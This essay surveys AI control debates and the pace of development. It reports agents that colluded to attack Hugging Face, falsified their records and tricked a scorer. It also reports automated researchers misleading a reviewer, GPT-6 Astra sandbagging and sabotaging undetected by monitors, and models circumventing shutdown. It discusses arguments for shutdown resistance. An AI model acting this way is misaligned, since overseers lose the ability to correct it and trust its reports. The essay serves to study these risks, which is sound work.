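The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents escaping their developers' control. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security problems, and had unintentionally given many of them problems with no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack. Most did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information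 for the group.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. This counts against the idea that AI will behave well once it is clever enough to understand what people want. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. The agents meant to fool the scorer but, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

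In his blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the Hugging Face hack matched pessimists' predictions even more closely than he had thought possible. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months before, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months, though she was not predicting a takeover by then. She worried more that later agents might hide their tracks, so that no warning this clear would come again.

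A milder reading is that the agents were trying very hard to get a good score. They faced impossible problems, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. On this view, developers need better scoring, fewer impossible tasks and stronger barriers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its test systems and watch its models' reasoning more closely, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

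The mild reading, that the agents wanted a high score rather than power, fits their motives better, but Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way. Motives matter more for the remedy, since developers can repair a scoring rule more easily than a hidden desire for control. The investigation could not settle which remedy would work. OpenAI limited its scope, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had already called for fuller investigations that would also look for root causes, and acknowledged that these might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

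Optimists and pessimists could disagree even about what a decision to hold back a faulty model shows. Suppose a company promises stricter standards after an incident like this one, then shelves its next model because internal tests show that it does not reliably stay within its authorisation. An optimist could point out that the tests worked and the company gave up a product because of them. A pessimist could answer that the company had still produced a model with a similar fault. The pessimist's point would be stronger if most of the model's training came after the promise.

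The most reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model achieved the best results so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated situations. It was much less likely than recent models to overstep the limits it had been given. Steady improvement of this kind would be somewhat surprising if alignment were hopeless with present methods.

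The "low" rating was higher than the "very low" that Anthropic had given until it changed its assessment that summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in security tests. Outsiders did not confirm the rating. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but it looked at how far the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

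A low risk of catastrophe does not mean that alignment is easy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its low rating on several claims: the models probably have little ability to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. A weak model with bad goals could therefore get the same rating as a strong model with good ones. As models become more capable, the claim about weak covert abilities will be harder to defend, and the argument will have to depend more on the others.

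The report also lists its limitations, including that models may notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the "very low" rating that Anthropic gave an older model, argues that such verdicts are sometimes more confident than their methods justify, though it adds that this does not show the model to be unsafe.

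### What can correctable systems show about uncorrectable ones?

People could still correct every system in these examples after it failed. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards afterwards. The disputed claim is about systems that people could no longer stop, so the behavior of today's AI, whether reassuring or worrying, is only indirect evidence about it.

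How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose a person thinks the control problem is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy, and that an incident like the one at Hugging Face had a 90% chance of happening if the problem is hard. If she thinks it had a 60% chance even if the problem is easy, because immature technology often fails, the incident should raise her belief in a hard problem from 50% to 60%. If she thinks it had only a 30% chance in that case, her belief should rise to 75%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the incident and still draw different conclusions if they expected different numbers of accidents from a technology that will eventually prove safe.

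Optimists reply that experience with one generation of AI carries over to the next. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers will first meet most problems in a form they can survive. The attack on Hugging Face supports this to some extent, because it revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's testing while the consequences were still limited, and other companies can learn from it.

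The weakness in the reply is that a gradual change in ability can produce a sudden change in what is possible. A prisoner who grows slightly stronger each day will eventually be able to force the door, and the guards can learn little from his earlier good behaviour if he behaved well only because the door held. Experience with weaker AI should therefore be a good guide to failures that appear whether or not the AI could get away with them, such as cheating on a test, but a poor guide to failures that appear only when the AI could win. Nobody has shown that today's models have a hidden tendency of this kind, but no existing test would reliably find one.

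The incidents of 2026 make it hard to believe that there is no control problem. Developers made special efforts to restrain the systems involved, which were weaker than the ones in dispute, and the systems still ignored limits they understood. The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether the problem is merely difficult or nearly impossible, a question that matters more for choosing the pace.

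### How difficulty affects the choice of pace

If AI will be aligned without special effort, slowing down does little to prevent a loss of control. Even then, developers who rely on ordinary training and market pressure can still go too fast, because customers need time to notice faults and developers need time to fix them before the next model arrives.

Delay helps most if the problem is hard but solvable, because researchers can then use an extra year to test their methods on one generation of AI before they have to rely on them for the next.

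If the control problem is extremely hard, a short delay barely helps. Suppose researchers need thirty years to solve it and dangerous AI is three years away. A one-year pause gives them four years instead of three, which is still far too few.

Most people are unsure how hard the problem is. Consider someone who gives a 20% chance to its being easy, a 50% chance to its being hard but solvable, and a 30% chance to its being too hard to solve in any time likely to be available. She thinks that researchers will certainly succeed in the easy case and certainly fail in the hopeless one. In the middle case she gives them a 40% chance of failure, which a year's delay would cut to 25%. Her overall chance of failure without the delay is

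0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1 = 50%,

and with the delay it is

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 42.5%.

The whole gain of seven and a half points comes from the middle case. If she became more pessimistic and moved some of her 50% from the middle case to the hopeless case, her estimate of the danger would rise, but the delay would be worth less to her.

Even if the control problem is hopeless, a short delay could help if people used it to find that out. A year of careful work on strong models might show that each control method fails once a model is capable enough to evade it. That result could persuade governments to support a much longer halt while they still had time to arrange one.

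## Will the control problem be solved in time, and would that be enough?

Researchers could solve the control problem too late, for example if they need ten years and dangerous AI arrives in five. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safety work has a deadline at every stage of AI development, because developers need to know how to make the next system safe before they build it. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause in which researchers solve the problem for good. A method that controls this year's models may fail on next year's, so safety research has to stay ahead of capabilities in each generation.

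The order of events therefore matters more than the date. The safety method has to come before the system that needs it, whether both arrive in 2028 or in 2048. A forum post, *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, distinguishes three reasons for wanting a technology to come later, and ordering is the main one for the control problem. OpenAI did this on a small scale in August 2026. It had decided that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it kept much of the work on Astra paused until that work could move to more secure computers, and it moved the safety research first.

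AI progress may become much faster once AI can do AI research, so one deadline for protective measures may come well before AI is dangerous in itself. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes that companies put these measures in place before progress speeds up, and pause if they have not.

### Does safety research need more time or better models?

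If safety research mainly needs calendar time, rapid AI progress hurts it. Some research is serial, meaning each step depends on the one before, so extra people cannot do the steps at once. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two examples from Nate Soares, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. A hundred physicists could not have found general relativity a hundred times faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the general reason. A second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing.

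Suppose the remaining safety research consists of four years of thinking that must be done in sequence and 60 person-years of work that researchers can divide among themselves. Ten researchers would need 4 + 60/10 = 10 years, and sixty would need 4 + 60/60 = 5 years. Any number of researchers would need more than four years, so if dangerous AI were three years away, hiring more of them would not be enough.

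Slow experiments also delay a solution to the control problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn that some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and that studying them may require many such runs. Capabilities are easier to measure, so they may improve faster than alignment. Institutions are slow too, and a company may train its next model before outsiders finish the kind of full investigation METR wanted after the Hugging Face attack.

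If safety research mainly needs capable models, faster progress can help it, at least up to a point. Researchers need such models partly as objects of study, which is why Amodei saw little use in slowing down in 2023. Hobbhahn and Räuker also thought that alignment might become easier with larger models. But they said that building stronger models just to test safety methods resembles gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The model might leak, and even news of its success could show rivals what is possible.

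Researchers could also use capable models to do safety research, which has long been short of people. Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated from a keyword search that only about 1 in 100 AI papers in 2021 dealt with safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. AI could fill the gap, and it could also speed up the steps that have to be done one after another. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would do four years of thinking in about five months.

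Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that human researchers do not have to work out on their own how to make superintelligence safe. They could first build AI that does safety research safely and as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the weaker system.

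Safety research probably needs both time and capable models. This favours fast progress until models can do much of the research, and slower progress after that, when extra capability may add more danger than help. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do safety research at the level of top experts, so there should be a period when such AI is available and disaster has not yet happened. That period might last years if capabilities are growing slowly by then, but could last only weeks if they are growing fast enough.

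### What have automated researchers achieved?

AI can already do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced several faults in language models with little human help. In a larger test, published that August, Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small, freely available models.

| Fault | What the model does wrong |
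|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions that someone has planted in a document or web page |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
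| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five copies of the AI researcher worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before it saw any results. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test material. The copy then trained the faulty model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The copies could see one another's scores and build on the best methods.

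The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 40% to 70%, for example, would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method could not score well by improving on only one test.

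For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the AI researchers worked towards only one test, the results did not generalise. Much of the success therefore depended on people choosing a good range of tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. The AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

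Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and improve their ideas. The AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have produced stronger ideas with more time and money. The comparison shows that AI can try many reasonable ideas cheaply, but not that it has better judgement than a good researcher.

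A smaller trial came closer to what companies would need, because the AI worked on a model slightly more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to raise an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same audit that produced the 65%, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of capabilities, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the gap is wide.

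The most serious limitation is that all ten faults were already known and measurable. A stronger model might have a new dangerous fault that nobody has a test for, and an automated researcher would then have no score to improve.

### When progress makes AI harder to check

Some of the AIs doing research in Chen and colleagues' study cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed. In most of these cases, the AIs resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded all the flagged methods. The monitor found them by reading records of the AIs' work, including the reasoning they wrote down before answering.

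Developers may not be able to rely on this kind of check for long. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

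OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings may be right, since a model can behave better and still be harder to check. But the loss of visibility makes the improvement less certain, because a model that hid its misbehaviour would also draw fewer flags. However, the evasion came largely in tests where Astra was told to evade, and OpenAI saw no sign of coded messages in its reasoning.

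Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

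Rapid progress can therefore both leave safety researchers short of time and make their finished work obsolete. If they spend two years learning to monitor written reasoning and the next design does most of its reasoning without writing it down, they have to find another method before the following deadline.

### Can people trust AI to make AI safe?

The plan to automate safety research looks circular. Developers want AI to help them solve alignment, but until they have solved it they do not know whether they can trust the AI's help. A misaligned AI might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas.

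In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan much like Barnett's chain, in which each AI helps people assess the next, up to superintelligence. They argue that the plan could fail without any sabotage. Even if the first AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own, every later assessment has to be right. If each had a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of getting ten in a row right would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

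The assessments are hard to get right because they depend on judgement. It is much harder to judge whether experiments on weak models show that a stronger model is honest than to check whether a program runs, and people's judgements may be wrong in consistent ways. An AI trained on human approval will tend to keep the mistakes people miss. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI designs a test for hidden plotting and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

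AI models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can catch many such errors now, but they will have fewer ways to do so in harder research.

Bowkis and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, worry that there may be no second attempt. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light, and their successors corrected the mistake without much harm. But safety researchers might discover a mistaken assessment only after a company had deployed a misaligned and very powerful AI.

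Carlsmith replies that weaker systems, whose work people can check, could do much of the research. An AI can match the top human experts without being superhuman, and people can still supervise it. He distinguishes empirical research, where experiments show whether an idea works, from conceptual research, which relies mostly on hard thinking and argument. Developers could automate the empirical research first, then use it to find better ways to detect deception and check the conceptual work. They would not have to trust the AI completely at the start, because their ability to check it would grow as they gave it more work.

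Chen and colleagues' results support the first half of this reply. Their AI researchers found good methods while the people running the study decided what counted as success. Nobody has yet shown the second half, that automated empirical research will make conceptual research much easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that empirical and conceptual research can be cleanly separated. Even an automated search for faults requires deciding which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it.

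The objection limits how far developers can safely take the plan, but does not defeat it. AI can do work that people know how to check. Deciding whether to build a stronger system still depends on judging all the evidence together, which gets harder as the systems improve. *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent just as errors begin to matter more.

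A company can also use the same AI to speed up capabilities research. Suppose, as before, that safety research needs ten years and dangerous AI is five years away. If AI makes safety research five times faster and capabilities research ten times faster, the safety work takes two years, but dangerous AI arrives in six months. Automated researchers help only if companies devote enough of the researchers' time and computing power to safety, or hold capabilities back while the safety work is done. Carlsmith is hopeful about automation, but he considers restraint important for this reason.

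### What is still dangerous once AI is under control?

If researchers solve the control problem in time, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, Hobbhahn and Räuker think faster progress becomes desirable. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks this kind of reasoning overlooks the main problem, which is how much power the technology gives to anyone who uses it. He points out that an obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it took orders from a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to acquire weapons capable of killing nearly everyone.

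Nielsen worries especially about "recipes for ruin", instructions simple and cheap enough to follow that a small group could use them to do catastrophic harm. Nobody knows of one today. He expects people to find some eventually if science continues under present institutions, and expects superintelligence to lead to their discovery sooner, though he presents this as an opinion. He adds that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on the defences around it. For example, a disease that would devastate one population may be harmless to an immune one.

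Speed is dangerous here if the means of attack arrive before the defence. AI can speed up defensive work too, but not all of it equally. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still need to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of patients. Slower progress would leave more time for these steps, but this would help only if people used the time to build defences.

Control also gives power to whoever has it. When AI improves slowly, a company or country that leads by six months has only a modest advantage. If AI produces a decade of scientific progress in those six months, the leader might gain a decisive military or economic advantage before anyone could catch up. But slowing down can also concentrate power. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that governments might enforce it by merging all advanced AI work into one project, or by letting one country police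 the rest. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore needs to know how a slowdown would work before deciding whether to support it.

Some accelerationists prefer to spread the technology as widely as possible. If companies publish their models for anyone to run, no single company or government can decide who gets to use them. People in poor countries, small firms and political opponents of the government would all have powerful AI of their own. This would give real but partial protection against domination. People may get the model for free, but they would still have to pay for hardware, and the owner of the largest data centres could run far more copies than anyone else.

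Wide access also makes misuse harder to prevent. A company can cut off a customer who abuses a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark describes a prototype virus that university and company researchers built with freely available models. The virus uses the computers it infects to run the AI that works out how to infect more.

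The risk also depends on how many people can use AI's most dangerous abilities. Suppose one person in ten million would use AI to attempt mass murder. A thousand users would probably include no such person, but a billion would include about a hundred. The other users could help defend against those hundred, which might be enough to stop some attacks. For example, they can repair a software flaw within hours of finding it. Stopping a new disease would be much harder, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

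A compromise is to publish each model after a delay, so that defenders have time to prepare. Rapid progress makes this compromise worse. A year-old model would still give people some protection against the leading company if models improved only slightly in a year, but it would be too weak to give much protection if they improved enormously. Publishing the newest model instead would leave defenders no time to prepare.

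Institutions may also fail to keep up, even if nobody misuses AI or tries to seize power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to driving. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brakes, however good the brakes are. Similarly, if a parliament needs three years to pass a law and companies release a new generation of AI every six months, they will have released six generations by the time the law passes.

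AI Impacts lists several objections to its own argument. AI will speed up the detection of problems and the response to them, as well as the problems themselves. It is unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to humanity's survival so far. The argument would also apply to many other technologies that people have managed to live with. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann blamed the dangers of technology on the speed of progress, yet he thought humanity tended to survive them.

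These objections are good reasons to doubt that speed alone would destroy humanity, but weaker reasons to think people would still be making the important decisions. An AI could draft a law on unemployment in a minute, but legislators would have to argue about who should pay for it, and voters would need time to see whether it worked. A government could go faster by leaving more of those decisions to AI, but people would then be giving up some of the control they had worked to keep.

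## Does the danger depend on AI becoming agentic?

An AI that only answers questions cannot take control from people by itself, because someone has to act on its answers. But many systems fall between answering and acting, and experts disagree about which ones count as agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent. All seven involved some ability to act without step-by-step direction, but the field had no standard way to measure that ability. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends partly on where people use the system. For example, a model has more autonomy when it runs a company's email account than when it drafts letters for a secretary to check.

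Four features matter most for the danger of losing control.

| Feature | Closer to a tool | Closer to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Length of plans | Suggests the next sentence of a letter | Plans a product launch over six months |
| Persistence | Keeps nothing when the conversation ends | Keeps notes and resumes work the next day |
| Freedom to act | Produces text for a person to read | Spends money, runs programs and sends messages |
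| Goals that hold across situations | Translates whatever sentence it receives | Pursues higher sales online, by phone and in talks with suppliers |

A system can have much of one feature and little of another. A chess program, for example, plays every game to win, but it can only move pieces on a board.

### How the same model can be a tool or an agent

A hotel manager who asks a language model how to fill more rooms in winter is using it as a tool. The model might suggest a discount for past guests, and she decides whether to offer it. Now suppose a programmer writes a short program that gives the same model the goal of filling the rooms, then repeatedly asks it what to do next, carries out its answer and reports the result. Without any retraining, the model has become an agent that can spend months changing prices, writing to guests and revising its plan as bookings come in, unless someone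 stops it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that people could turn a very capable question-answering system into an agent in this way, deliberately or by accident. They describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals. They claim that AI needs all three to pose these dangers, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The hotel manager's model already had the intelligence, and the program supplied the other two.

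"Most kinds" leaves some out, because an AI with no access to the outside world can still influence the people who talk to it. Altman's worry about systems that people cannot understand applies here too. People who always followed an AI's advice would have stopped deciding for themselves, even if the AI had no goals of its own and so wasn't steering them toward anything in particular.

### Why an agent might resist being switched off

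Much of the concern about agents comes from the argument that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. This argument is called instrumental convergence.

1. An AI has a lasting goal and chooses actions that serve it.
2. For most goals, it will do better if it keeps running and has more money, computing power and influence.
3. It will therefore tend to seek these things, whatever its goal is.
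4. If people try to switch it off or take its resources away, it will tend to resist.

Staying in operation helps with most goals, even for things that are not agents. A thermostat can keep a room warm only while it has power, but it does nothing to prevent being unplugged. An AI would need agency to act to keep itself running. It must have a lasting goal, work out that a shutdown would interfere with that goal, and be free to try to prevent the shutdown.

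It is unclear how agentic an AI system must be to be dangerous. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following many fixed reactions, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house but would not search for new ways to do so. She thinks many useful systems could work like this, and that nobody knows how close a system can get to single-minded pursuit of a goal before it becomes dangerous. Some of today's agents are already much more goal-directed than this robot. The ones that attacked Hugging Face searched for ways to get a high score that their developers had not intended.

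### What the shutdown argument leaves unproved

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an AI that shuts down when asked, does not try to stop people from asking, and otherwise does its work well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), argues that instrumental convergence does not show that designing such an AI is hard in the cases that matter most.

One gap in the argument that an AI would resist shutdown is that the AI may have several goals. Staying switched on might help it keep a warehouse full, but resisting shutdown would work against any goal it had of respecting people's wishes. The argument also has to show that an AI would resist even when carrying on would destroy humanity. That would defeat many goals, including stocking a warehouse to serve customers, since there would be no customers left.

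Defenders of the argument can answer that a badly trained AI might have the goal of keeping shelves full, without regard for customers. That is possible, but they have to show that training is likely to produce such goals. So instrumental convergence adds little to the case for danger unless alignment is already difficult.

Experiments do not settle the matter either. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest instruction brought Grok 4's rate down to 2% as well. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated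 the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. He also notes that the study used a single task, in which continuing would have hurt nobody.

Thorstad has similar doubts about two mathematical results. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will prevent its off switch from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent prefers. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that agents would probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations if every set of goals that fits their training were equally likely. Thorstad thinks this ignores how well models generalise, and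 compares them to a person who has learned not to steal a garden snake and will not steal an albino one just because it is unfamiliar.

The dog is a comforting example partly because people have bred dogs to be obedient for thousands of years. Nobody has done this with AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going even though they knew they were breaking limits. Those limits were not orders to shut down, so the attack does not refute Thorstad, but it makes it risky to assume that an agent will give enough weight to what people want. Thorstad shows that the arguments for shutdown resistance are incomplete, not that powerful agents would let people switch them off.

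### Can AI be very capable without being an agent?

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, in which people would have many specialised systems that together could do any task at a superhuman level. One might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost, and none would pursue long-term goals of its own across all these fields. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a 2019 map of the disagreements, says the proposal works only if separate systems can compete with a single integrated one and agents don't emerge by accident from the parts.

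People specialise in much the same way, but perhaps only because one brain cannot learn everything. A computer has no such limit, so the comparison may support Drexler less than it seems to. AI companies have since put most of their effort into general models that can do many kinds of work, though the services Drexler described are still possible.

Bengio and his colleagues proposed another approach, Scientist AI, in 2025. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain its data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. A doctor could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver and receive a probability, but the system would have no goal that depended on whether anyone took the drug.

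Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, so they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead learn from statements about who claimed what. If someone wrote on a web page that a medicine worked, the training data would record only that the person had claimed it, and the system would have to judge from all the evidence whether it was true. Training would never reward the system for what happened after people used its predictions, so it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

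Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous version of this system. Under their assumptions,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and they expect C to be small because nothing in training would reward this.

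Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The formula shows what must be true for Scientist AI to be safe, but the case that it is true still rests on informal reasoning. Bengio and his colleagues also have no finished method for preparing the training data. Their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

### Will people leave tools as tools?

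Even a perfect tool may soon be made into an agent. The hotel manager has good reason to want the agent, because it saves her the work of reading advice and carrying it out. If a rival hotel uses one and fills its rooms, she may feel she has to do the same. Toner expects strong commercial pressure for systems that can take on long, complicated tasks with little review. Bengio and colleagues, who consider more autonomous systems more dangerous, add that competing companies and countries will tend to choose them.

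Competition may also favour less safe agents over safer ones. Thorstad discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Thorstad illustrates the drawback with a small game that ends after two moves unless the player presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the board. The indifferent agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the extra moves led to a thousand coins. A company might therefore be tempted to sell the ordinary agent.

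Grace replies that customers do not want unlimited agency. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strongly goal-directed AI tends to do things its users dislike, those users will pay for less goal-directed AI instead. But Grace accepts that the market will probably produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the users.

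Another reply is to let people have agents but have a tool check them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software update. Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and other safeguards would check the update independently. Bengio and colleagues' version blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is too high. The checker has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find ways around it. Bengio and colleagues do not think technology alone can keep people from removing the check, so they also call for laws and treaties.

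By late 2026, companies were using agents widely. Anthropic's automated safety researchers worked for up to 48 hours on a problem, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. AI already does more than answer questions, so people who say it will remain a tool must mean something else. They may mean that agents will never develop the kind of agency that makes them resist people, or that people should limit what agents can do. Toner quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". This combines a prediction that people can keep control with a policy recommendation that somebody has to carry out.

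Someone can also doubt that AI is a tool without thinking of it as a new species. Toner suggests comparing it to a market or a bureaucracy. Neither has a mind, but each can push society in a direction nobody chose, and people cannot simply put it down when they have finished with it.

### How experts divide

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether people who hold different pictures of AI also hold different views of the risk. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows five of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each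 group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
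| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People with what Field calls the "controllable tool" view tended to see future AI as a tool they could turn off and to think that others overstated the risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AI to develop drives of its own and took catastrophe more seriously. The clusters also matched how soon people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

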